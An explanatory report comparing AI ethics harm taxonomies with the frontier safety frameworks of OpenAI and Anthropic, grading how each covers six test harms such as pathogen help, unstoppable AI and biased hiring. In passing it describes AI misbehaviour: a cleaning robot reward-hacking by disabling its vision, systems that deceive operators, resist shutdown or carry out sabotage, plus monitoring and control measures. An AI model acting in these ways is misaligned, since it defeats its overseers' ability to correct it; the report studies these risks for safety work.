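# What AI ethics taxonomies and frontier safety frameworks each leave out

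## Two ways of listing AI harms, and how to tell what a list leaves out

A harm taxonomy is a list that sorts the harms or risks of artificial intelligence (AI) into named categories, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or the development of weapons. Academics, companies and public bodies have published many of them, most since 2020. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 74 such documents and extracted 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk from them.

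Lists like these are older than AI. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) describes them as central to risk management in aerospace, defence and health care. Engineers use them to choose what to test, auditors to organise what they report, and managers to decide where safeguards should go. *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (2024) warns against mistaking a taxonomy for a safety solution. But omissions still have consequences. If a testing team's list has no entry for discrimination, the team has no reason to test for it, so the report includes no results on it and managers have nothing to act on.

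### AI ethics and AI safety

Two research traditions have shaped much of this work. AI ethics grew out of older studies of how algorithms affect society. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, write that it gained momentum once deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, give two cases. The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused families of fraud on the basis of AI-generated risk profiles, and its demands for repayment pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty. An algorithm meant to allocate health care by need used past spending on each patient to measure that need. It discriminated against Black patients because less had been spent on their care.

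Researchers who study cases like these meet mainly at two conferences founded in 2018, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) runs FAccT, which its *Thought Provoking Research on Societal Impacts of AI* (2023) describes as a computer science conference with a cross-disciplinary focus. Harm taxonomies from this tradition, which this report calls ethics taxonomies, start from harms to people and groups.

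AI safety started from machines that did not yet exist. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI system far more intelligent than people could escape human control and cause human extinction. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the worry into a research agenda for ordinary machine learning. Their subject was accidents, cases in which a designer has one objective in mind and the finished system does something harmful and unexpected. They set out five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

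- negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that gets the cleaning done faster;
- reward hacking: it earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision;
- scalable oversight: it must learn to throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, although people can check its choices only rarely;
- safe exploration: it tries out new ways of mopping and must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet;
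- distributional shift: it carries habits learned in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

None of this requires a superintelligent machine, and Amodei and colleagues thought extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. The field has no peer-reviewed conference devoted to it alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that its newest work often appears as preprints and blog posts.

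Since 2023, AI safety concerns have also entered company policy. A frontier framework is a developer's published policy on the severe risks of its most capable models and the steps the company will take at set levels of capability. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count twelve companies with such a policy after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The frameworks center on an if-then rule. The developer picks a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards, such as the point at which a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, protection against theft of the model and filters against misuse must meet a matching standard. Stelling and colleagues argue that the framework should commit the company to pausing development or deployment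 if these safeguards cannot meet that standard.

The categories are mostly fixed in advance. Typical ones are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or hazards. When Stelling and colleagues looked for commitments to search for risks not yet known, most of the twelve companies scored near zero. A harm omitted from the first draft may therefore stay out until someone revises the list.

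An entry in a frontier safety framework can now have legal consequences that an entry in a scholarly taxonomy does not. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines as large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models. Providers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

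### The quarrel of 2023

The two traditions began arguing publicly in the spring of 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper critical of large language models, and several of that paper's authors objected. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes one of them, Margaret Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that short-term and long-term risks both deserved to be taken seriously. The *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR,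 the research institute that co-author Timnit Gebru founded, urged regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. The Center for AI Safety then published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, named the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories. *Nature* responded with an editorial against talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", which Price and Connelly (2023) rebutted in *Nature and the Machines*. An article in *Scientific American* argued that the real threat was wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software. The executive committee of FAccT and more than 250 members of its community signed a statement pointing to years of research on harms such as biased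 algorithms that deny people life-saving health care. Much of the dispute was about whether talk of extinction draws attention away from such harms, which experiments can help address.

### The double claim

The argument was about priorities, but anyone can check a related claim against documents. The first half of that claim is that ethics taxonomies tend to leave out catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of death, injury or damage on a very large scale (each law or framework sets its own threshold). The two kinds that matter most are loss of control and mass-casualty misuse. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Mass-casualty misuse is the deliberate use of AI to kill or injure many people, for example with a biological or chemical weapon.

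Frontier frameworks tend to leave out rights and labour harms: discrimination, privacy loss, surveillance, poor conditions for data workers, and harm to jobs and pay.

Roytburg and Miller make a similar charge about policy. They write that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, and that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not address long-term catastrophic risks. They make this charge in their conclusion and cite only a few documents for it. Their own data cover who writes papers with whom, so the charge needs separate evidence. Because it is about tendencies, it can't be settled by a single case, such as an ethics taxonomy that lists bioweapons or a safety framework that omits discrimination.

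The two labels separate people and concerns less cleanly than the quarrel suggested. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who studies the divide, signed both the extinction statement and the FAccT statement. Some other participants also crossed over, including Alan Chan, who signed the FAccT statement after helping to write the extinction statement and gather signatures for it. Chan and Jan Brauner called the choice between present and future harms a "false dichotomy", because both kinds of harm come from systems that do not reliably do what their designers intend and from companies under pressure to release them. For example, an ethics researcher can describe the health-care algorithm as old inequality written into software and a safety researcher as a badly chosen objective, and both are right. VentureBeat reported that Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who signed the FAccT statement,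 wrote on Twitter that present harms and uncertain future hazards both warrant urgent attention. Even the pause letter raised propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as loss of control.

Researchers who sort the field into two camps tend to qualify the division. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) adopts the two names "for the sake of convenience", and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call their own binary a practical assumption. Bo and colleagues instead sorted the 93 researchers in their survey into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative work. Among authors with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's sample, 51% had a record that mixed keywords from both fields. Keywords are a generous test, since one mention of fairness in a safety paper is enough to count, but the figure is still inconsistent with two sealed camps. The labels describe kinds of document better than they describe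 people, because a person can hold both sets of concerns while a list has to choose its headings.

### Six test harms

Comparing lists heading by heading runs into a difficulty with words. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or that citizens are free from government surveillance. Two lists can share that heading and have nothing else in common. Six concrete events avoid the problem, because for each one a reader can ask where in a given document it would go:

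- **A novice gets help making a pathogen.** Someone with no training in biology uses a model to produce an agent that could kill many people.
- **Operators cannot stop an AI system.** It goes on acting against their intentions, and neither correction nor shutdown reliably works.
- **A hiring tool ranks women lower** than men with equal qualifications.
- **Data workers label traumatic material for low pay.** They sort violent or sexual text and images so that a developer can train a model or its filters.
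- **A state tracks a minority with AI**, for instance through face recognition in public places.
- **Many workers lose jobs or pay** because employers use AI to do their work.

The first two are catastrophic risks, and the other four are rights and labour harms. If both parts of the claim are right, most ethics taxonomies will have no suitable category for the pathogen or the unstoppable system, and most frontier frameworks will have none for the other four.

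Slattery and colleagues built an integrated taxonomy, meaning one intended to cover catastrophic risks as well as harms to rights and labour. In it, the pathogen belongs under weapon development and mass harm, the hiring tool under unfair discrimination, the tracked minority under surveillance at scale, and the lost jobs under inequality and employment quality. The data workers are harder to place. The employment entry mentions exploitative dependencies between workers and employers, but as a result of the widespread use of AI, whereas labelling harms workers while the system is still being built. Any list that starts from what a finished model does will tend to leave out such harms, regardless of its compilers' views on labour.

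### Five grades of coverage

"Covers" and "omits" are too coarse for this purpose, and two recent studies used finer scales. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) drew on scores for 684 US federal documents. A document scored 1 on a risk if it never mentioned it, 2 if it mentioned it briefly without any specific measure, and 3 if it included measures with clear procedures. The document had to discuss the risk itself, so describing governance structures did not count as covering governance failure unless the text explained how those structures might fail. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it reached the top score, so simply counting mentions would have overstated how well they covered the risks. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) compares a taxonomy drawn from Reddit comments with the one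 by Slattery and colleagues, and marks each risk as covered, partially covered or not covered.

Neither scale has a grade for a document that names a harm and then excludes it, or a separate grade for a heading that requires someone to act. The five grades below cover both cases.

| Grade | What the document does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Category with a duty attached | Has a heading for the harm and says who must test, report or act | CBRN weapons in a frontier framework with a capability threshold |
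| Category only | Has a heading for the harm and asks nothing of anyone | Job automation in the taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues |
| Mention under another heading | Touches on the harm in an entry about something else | Dangerous capabilities in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, split between entries such as malware and propaganda |
| Declared out of scope | Names the harm and says that it will not deal with it | Fairness in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
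| Absent | Contains nothing about the harm | AI welfare in *Move Fast and Mend Things* |

The two lowest grades, stated exclusion and unexplained absence, look alike in a table of ticks and crosses, but they are evidence of different things. Amodei and colleagues made a choice of scope when they wrote that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy" and then turned to accidents. Readers of a stated exclusion know that the harm exists, know to look elsewhere for it, and can dispute the scope. An unexplained absence may be an oversight, a judgement that the harm is too unlikely to list, or an assumption that another law or department deals with it, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

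Declaring an exclusion does not always justify it, though. A single research paper can leave out fairness with little harm when other people are working on it. If every framework in an industry excludes the same harm and no other policy covers it, explaining the exclusion does not help the people harmed.

A low grade is also better evidence that a document pays little attention to a risk than that people are unprotected from it. Hung and colleagues caution that a risk with little coverage in AI-specific documents may still fall under general law, and that extensive coverage does not guarantee effective governance. Employment discrimination law can apply to the hiring tool whether or not any AI company lists the harm. A grade for one document also does not establish what a company does. A developer whose frontier framework does not mention gender bias may still test for it and publish the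 result in a first-party report, which is the developer's own account of a model, such as the system card released with it.

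## What the texts of ethics taxonomies cover and omit

Four texts written between 2021 and 2024 are a fair test of the claim about ethics taxonomies. Researchers still build on them, and together they represent the usual ways of compiling a taxonomy: expert workshops, reviews of published research and records of actual incidents. Three of the four mention AI helping people make weapons, but none has a heading for an AI system that its operators cannot stop.

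### Four ways of making a list

The oldest list comes from inside an AI company. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, set out 21 risks in six areas. They worked at DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. In *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), a shorter version for the FAccT conference, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues describe the method. DeepMind researchers held workshops to foresee what could go wrong with language models. They then searched research papers, policy reports and news articles for anything they had missed. The six areas, with an example of each, are:

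- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity: OpenAI's GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases;
- information hazards: a model leaks private details from its training data;
- misinformation: a medical chatbot built on GPT-3 agreed that a fictitious patient should kill themselves;
- malicious uses: a fraudster has a model imitate a relative to get someone's bank details;
- human-computer interaction: people overestimate a chatbot because it seems human, and rely on it when they shouldn't;
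- automation, access and environment: automation makes some jobs worse.

The report labels each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". In 2021 it labeled all four malicious uses "anticipated": disinformation, fraud, code for cyberattacks or weapons, and illegitimate surveillance.

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) sorts the harms described in 172 articles and frameworks into five types. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, found these sources by searching the ACM's database of computing literature for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "allocative harm" and following up citations. Representational harms are demeaning or distorted portrayals of a group, as when an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of Black women. Allocative harms deny people resources or opportunities, as when a job-matching system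 puts men's CVs first. Quality-of-service harms occur when systems work worse for some people. One study of speech recognition found a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Interpersonal harms include stalking, as when a man used a car's app to follow his former girlfriend. Social system harms damage whole societies, as when bots sway votes.

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) wrote *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* to give people a list they could use to test models. Thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government drew up categories in one workshop and discussed how far those categories could be measured in a second. Thirty more researchers joined at a FAccT session in 2023, and over a year a team of thirty reviewed the literature on each category.

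Seven of the resulting categories apply to a model before anyone has given it a particular use: bias (stereotypes), cultural values and sensitive content (hate speech), disparate performance (worse results for some groups), privacy (memorised personal data), environmental costs (carbon emissions), financial costs (computing bills), and data and content moderation labour (workers' pay and conditions). Five more concern society: trustworthiness and autonomy (people stop believing the news), inequality, marginalisation and violence (filters that suppress slurs a community has reclaimed), concentration of authority (state surveillance), labour and creativity (plagiarised work), and ecosystem and environment (widening gaps in resources).

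*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* contains the most recent of the four lists. The list grew out of the AIAAIC Repository, a public record of more than 1,500 incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems. From June 2023, a group of over 25 volunteers met at least every two weeks to replace the repository's old categories. They surveyed about 50 of its users, read earlier taxonomies and human rights charters, and asked outside experts for comments. Between February and April 2024, they tested their drafts on 39 incidents, making more than 1,000 annotations and rewriting definitions where annotators disagreed.

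The finished taxonomy groups 69 specific harms into nine types: autonomy (for example, identity theft), physical (bodily injury), psychological (addiction), reputational (defamation), financial and business (lost earnings), human rights and civil liberties (false imprisonment), societal and cultural (job losses), political and economic (electoral interference), and environmental (heavy water use by data centres).

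### Where the six test harms go

The table gives each list's grade for the six test harms. No entry gets the top grade, which requires a category with a duty attached, because a research paper cannot oblige anyone to act. Several of the texts still recommend safeguards, as Solaiman and colleagues do throughout the societal half of their list.

| Test harm | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Shelby and colleagues | Solaiman and colleagues | AIAAIC taxonomy |
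|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice gets help making a pathogen | Mention under another heading | Absent | Mention under another heading | Category only |
| Operators cannot stop an AI system | Declared out of scope | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| A hiring tool ranks women lower | Category only | Category only | Category only | Category only |
| Data workers label traumatic material for low pay | Declared out of scope | Category only | Category only | Category only |
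| A state tracks a minority with AI | Category only | Category only | Category only | Mention under another heading |
| Many workers lose jobs or pay | Category only | Category only | Category only | Category only |

The taxonomies have a category for the four rights and labour harms in 14 of 16 cells, and for the two catastrophic risks in one of eight. This supports the first half of the double claim, that ethics taxonomies leave out catastrophic risks, but the support is much stronger for loss of control than for mass-casualty misuse.

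Three of the lists at least partly cover the pathogen. Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2021 that models might help people write malware or the code for autonomous weapons. That entry is about software, so a biological agent fits it loosely. Dangerous instructions might also fit under their information hazards, which include "safety-critical information" as well as private data.

Solaiman and colleagues note in one sentence that a few evaluations test whether a language model can help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. The sentence is in an entry on militarisation, surveillance and weaponisation, which belongs to their category on concentration of authority. Most of that entry is about governments and armies. A tester who wanted to find out what an untrained individual could do with a model would learn from it that such evaluations exist, but little else.

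The clearest entry is in the AIAAIC taxonomy, which is based on incidents. Its definition of "violence/armed conflict" includes the development of biological and chemical weapons, and its definition of "loss of life" even mentions extinction. This is surprising, because its volunteers write that their first version "deliberately focused on near-term risks and documented harms".

Shelby and colleagues mention "weapons of war" under political and civic harms, but they mean algorithmic systems that people use as weapons. They don't discuss a model that helps someone build a weapon, so the table lists the pathogen as absent.

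The headings closest to the risk of a system that nobody can stop are about other problems. "Loss of agency or control" in the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues refers to people's control over their own lives. Their example is a worker who lost concentration after a photo app showed her a picture of her dead mother. The AIAAIC entry on loss of autonomy or agency is about people and organisations that can no longer make informed decisions. Solaiman and colleagues come closer when they say that language models can behave deceptively in some cases, because a system that deceives its operators is harder to correct. But they say this in an entry about users who trust AI output too much, and the entry does not cover what happens if operators lose control.

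Only the DeepMind report explains why it leaves such risks out. Weidinger and colleagues excluded risks that they expected to depend on capabilities "several years in the future" and those that require superintelligence, and referred readers to the literature on AI safety. The 2022 version also covers only the language models of its day. Neither version says these risks are unreal, and the 2022 text says that many present risks intersect with longer-term concerns.

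But an exclusion based on time needs regular review. The DeepMind team finished its report in the summer of 2021 and called it a snapshot that would need updating. The language models described in the report wrote code that still needed human correction to run smoothly. Anyone who applies the 2021 list unchanged to a current model is relying on a forecast about GPT-3 and its immediate successors.

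On the same page, Weidinger and colleagues limit their report to the operation of language models and leave out harms from training them, including the working conditions of data annotators. The other three lists include these workers. The AIAAIC entry on labour exploitation, for example, covers the use of underpaid or offshore labour to develop a system.

The other weak spot in how ethics taxonomies cover rights and labour harms, their own subject, is state surveillance. The AIAAIC taxonomy has no entry by that name. An annotator would have to split the case of the tracked minority between discrimination and privacy loss, and the definition of privacy loss gives cyberattacks and the malicious publication of personal details as its examples.

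### Later versions of the DeepMind list

DeepMind researchers returned to the subject two years later in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023). They proposed testing at three levels: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. The first level includes "advanced capabilities that present safety hazards".

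Most of the areas also have new names. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) lists six groups for the DeepMind taxonomy. Misinformation and malicious use keep their old names. The other four are representation and toxicity, information and safety, socioeconomic and environmental harms, and human autonomy and integrity. Safety-critical information was already part of information hazards in 2021, but the name "information and safety" makes it more prominent. None of the six names refers to a system that acts against its operators, and "human autonomy" again refers to people.

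Researchers outside DeepMind provided better evidence of what its taxonomy was missing. Slattery and colleagues built their repository of AI risks by trying to fit risks from many other documents into the DeepMind taxonomy, changing it where they did not fit. According to Rao and colleagues, Slattery's team had to add a seventh area, on AI system safety, failures and limitations. So the six original areas did not fully cover what safety researchers were describing.

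Other researchers have reused these lists. Rao and colleagues describe a set of "Risk Cards" for language models that combines the DeepMind categories with those of Shelby and colleagues. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored model developers on the seven categories that Solaiman and colleagues had designed for models without a particular use. They left out the five societal categories, one of which contains the sentence about biological weapons. They also excluded reports from specialist evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, because these covered topics outside the study's scope, including biosecurity. Reuel and colleagues had good reason to choose categories that developers could assess before deployment, but reusing only part of a taxonomy can easily drop a topic that the original mentions only briefly.

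### Why documented harms make an incomplete list

How a taxonomy is made explains much of what it omits. The AIAAIC volunteers started with incidents and wrote categories to fit them. If no AI system has ever escaped its operators' control and caused a public disaster, the repository has no such incident for annotators to classify, so their disagreements can't reveal that a category is missing. Solaiman and colleagues include slightly more, covering impacts that people have already documented or that follow directly from current and emerging methods, but this still excludes harms with no visible path from today's systems.

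Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 sources. Because researchers can write about harms that have not happened, these sources could have included work on loss of control. But the eight initial search terms, among them "sociotechnical harm" and "representational harm", came from the vocabulary of AI ethics, while safety researchers usually write about risk, accidents or alignment. Following citations widened the search only partly. Shelby and colleagues cite a paper on bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI, but in their taxonomy they use it for financial harm and technological unemployment.

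In DeepMind's workshops, Weidinger and colleagues accepted risks that nobody had yet observed in language models, which allowed them to list malicious code in 2021. A list limited to documented harms would have omitted it then. The revised text by Solaiman and colleagues now reports that hackers linked to Russia, North Korea, Iran and China use language models in their cyber operations.

Incident databases can also include harms that have not happened yet, within limits. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur. Annotators who use the AIAAIC taxonomy also mark each harm as actual or potential. To count as potential, a harm must seem reasonably likely from the reports about a particular incident. Annotators would therefore record a near miss in which a self-driving car almost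 hits someone, but would have no reason to record a danger that has not yet produced even a near miss.

Method does not fully explain what a taxonomy covers. The AIAAIC volunteers included extinction in a definition even though they had no documented case of it, so authors can go beyond their data if they want to. They also knew about the more extreme risks, because the literature they reviewed included "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" and a *Science* article on managing extreme AI risks. They chose to concentrate on the near term because, they argue, researchers and others had spent much less time on the near-term harms of these technologies than on their benefits and risks. They cite the article "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction" in support.

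The AIAAIC taxonomy classifies harms and leaves out their causes, so that people can apply it to any technology. Loss of control is a cause, or at least a description of how harm comes about, so the totals might not show it even if more incidents were documented. If an AI system ignored its operators and shut down a power grid, annotators could file the event under damage to critical infrastructure, and under loss of life if people died. They could file a blackout caused by human hackers under the same categories. The volunteers have considered adding causes, but say this would require more analysis and interpretation.

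Taxonomy writers who include only documented harms can defend this as a standard of evidence, since anyone who doubts an entry can look up the case behind it. Solaiman and colleagues concentrate on "active, measurable, harmful impacts" because they want people to evaluate them, which requires something definite to measure. The AIAAIC volunteers want to help citizens, journalists and campaigners report what has gone wrong, and a heading for events that have never happened would be of little use to, for example, someone whose benefits an algorithm has just stopped.

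This is a good defence of an incident record but a weaker one of a checklist for testing models before release. When harms are small and repeated, developers can learn from early cases. If the first case could kill thousands of people, they need to test for it beforehand, using indirect evidence such as what a model can explain about growing a pathogen. A list limited to harms that have already occurred doesn't prompt them to run such tests.

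The standard also favors some people's injuries over others', because what gets documented depends partly on who has the means and the motive to document it. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their sources are mostly in English and reflect mainly Western views, and that they did not survey the work of community campaigners. The AIAAIC volunteers observe that companies have little incentive to report incidents that could expose them to lawsuits. Shelby and colleagues also warn that a structured list can limit its users' imagination, and they tell readers not to treat theirs as final and to keep looking for novel harms.

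### Lists from 2025

New taxonomies based on incidents are still appearing. The *Repository Update* (December 2025) to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues started, added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories. One addition is a taxonomy of generative AI failures drawn from 499 publicly reported incidents. Like the AIAAIC volunteers' work, it can include only harms that have been publicly reported.

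Some researchers concerned with the social effects of AI have begun to name mass-casualty misuse. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 people that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. Staff of Hugging Face, the AI Now Institute and Google DeepMind co-wrote the report, as did Yacine Jernite, who also worked on the taxonomy by Solaiman and colleagues. The report sorts harms partly by intent and gives bioterrorism as an example of deliberate misuse. It also lists expanded harm taxonomies as one of its five research priorities.

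François and colleagues produced a research agenda, not yet a finished taxonomy that testers could apply. Their scheme has a broad class of unintentional harms, meaning damage that nobody built the system to cause. An AI system that its operators could not stop would fall into this class, along with every other accident.

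## What the texts of frontier frameworks cover and omit

The frontier frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic reverse the pattern of the ethics taxonomies. Both companies list help with biological weapons and AI systems that act against their operators, and say what they will do about these risks. Neither framework has a category for biased hiring tools, the treatment of data workers, state surveillance or lost jobs. At least two other developers list discrimination in their frameworks, so the format allows companies to include it.

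OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying it in September 2026. Anthropic revises its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) more often, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

### From a named risk to a decision

OpenAI describes its if-then rule in enough detail to follow one risk all the way through. For biological weapons there are five steps:

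1. OpenAI names the risk. It has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each one it writes a threat model, which is an account of how the capability could lead to severe harm.
2. It sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or can carry out the whole process of making one without a person.
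3. It tests the model. Automated tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions such as how to fix a laboratory process that has gone wrong. OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker may find a way around refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the automated tests leave doubt, it can add expert testing or laboratory studies.
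4. It matches safeguards to the threshold. Before OpenAI releases a model at the High level, it has to show that malicious users can't get the dangerous help. The model might refuse reliably, monitors might catch abusers in time, or only trusted users might get access. OpenAI also has to protect the model against theft.
5. It decides. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

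At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. It must halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

This rule came close to being tested in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, one of its upcoming models, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also contributed to these decisions. Training and tests on Astra that met the new security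 requirements continued, while many other jobs stayed paused. The evidence on Astra was still preliminary at that point, but by 1 September it was firm enough for the company to make Astra the first model it placed at the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic's policy once worked similarly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version matched levels of capability with required safeguards, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It still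 promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

Many of the firm commitments that remain are about reporting. Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the report must cover what the models can do, which safeguards exist and how much risk is left, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether this is good enough. If their case depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it.

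OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

### The risks on each list

The two companies agree on most of the risks but not on all of them.

| Risk domain | OpenAI | Anthropic |
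|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Tracked, High threshold | Threshold for help to people with basic technical training |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Tracked, Critical threshold | Threshold for replacing scarce experts |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold of its own |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Threshold for automated research |
| AI that acts against its operators | Research Categories | Threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings |
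| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | No threshold of its own |

OpenAI's Research Categories are areas that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI promises to study these threats and develop tests for them, but it has not set a threshold in these areas that would hold back a release.

The next table gives the grades for the six test harms.

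| Test harm | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A novice gets help making a pathogen | Category with a duty attached | Category with a duty attached |
| Operators cannot stop an AI system | Category with a duty attached | Category with a duty attached |
| A hiring tool ranks women lower | Mention under another heading | Absent |
| Data workers label traumatic material for low pay | Absent | Absent |
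| A state tracks a minority with AI | Absent | Absent |
| Many workers lose jobs or pay | Absent | Absent |

The duties under the top grade differ greatly in strength. For the pathogen, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. For the system that nobody can stop, its closest category is "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", which includes the ability to resist shutdown, and there OpenAI must do research. Anthropic has a threshold for systems that could carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely. In its Risk Reports, it must describe these systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk.

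OpenAI mentions bias only once, in brackets, while explaining why it no longer tracks persuasion. It says that it continues to study its models' effects on people, including "preventing bias in our products". Anthropic states that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important" and refers readers to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. This excludes other harms in a sense, but doesn't name them. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic considered and excluded surveillance or data work, so the table counts those harms as absent.

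Job losses are an odd omission, because both companies measure how well AI can do people's jobs. One way for a model to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it helps each of the company's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Both companies are worried that AI could progress faster than their ability to control it, but neither threshold covers what would happen to the engineers.

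None of the changes in Anthropic's (2026) history of its policy added a new kind of harm to its list. Versions 3.1 to 3.3, all from the spring of 2026, clarified the threshold for AI research, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over external review and redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

### Why a biased hiring tool fails OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five of its published criteria. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The table shows how the criteria apply to two of the test harms.

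| Criterion | Help with a pathogen | Biased hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: a causal path leads from the capability to severe harm | Yes: a novice gets instructions, makes the agent and releases it | Only if many small losses add up to severe harm |
| Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Yes: tests cover each stage of making a weapon | Yes for bias: testers can submit matching CVs under men's and women's names |
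| Severe: the harm could reach the defined scale | Yes | No |
| Net new: nobody could do this, at this scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Yes, if the model adds enough to what novices could already do | Mostly no: employers and older software already did it |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Yes | Mostly no: employers can correct rankings and courts can award compensation |

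OpenAI does not discuss hiring tools, but the severity criterion alone excludes this one. If each woman the tool wrongly rejected lost $50,000 in pay, it would have to wrongly reject four million women before the total reached $200 billion. Even then, much of the loss might not count as economic damage, because the men hired in their place would earn the money instead. A total in dollars doesn't measure the injustice, which lies in who gets the job.

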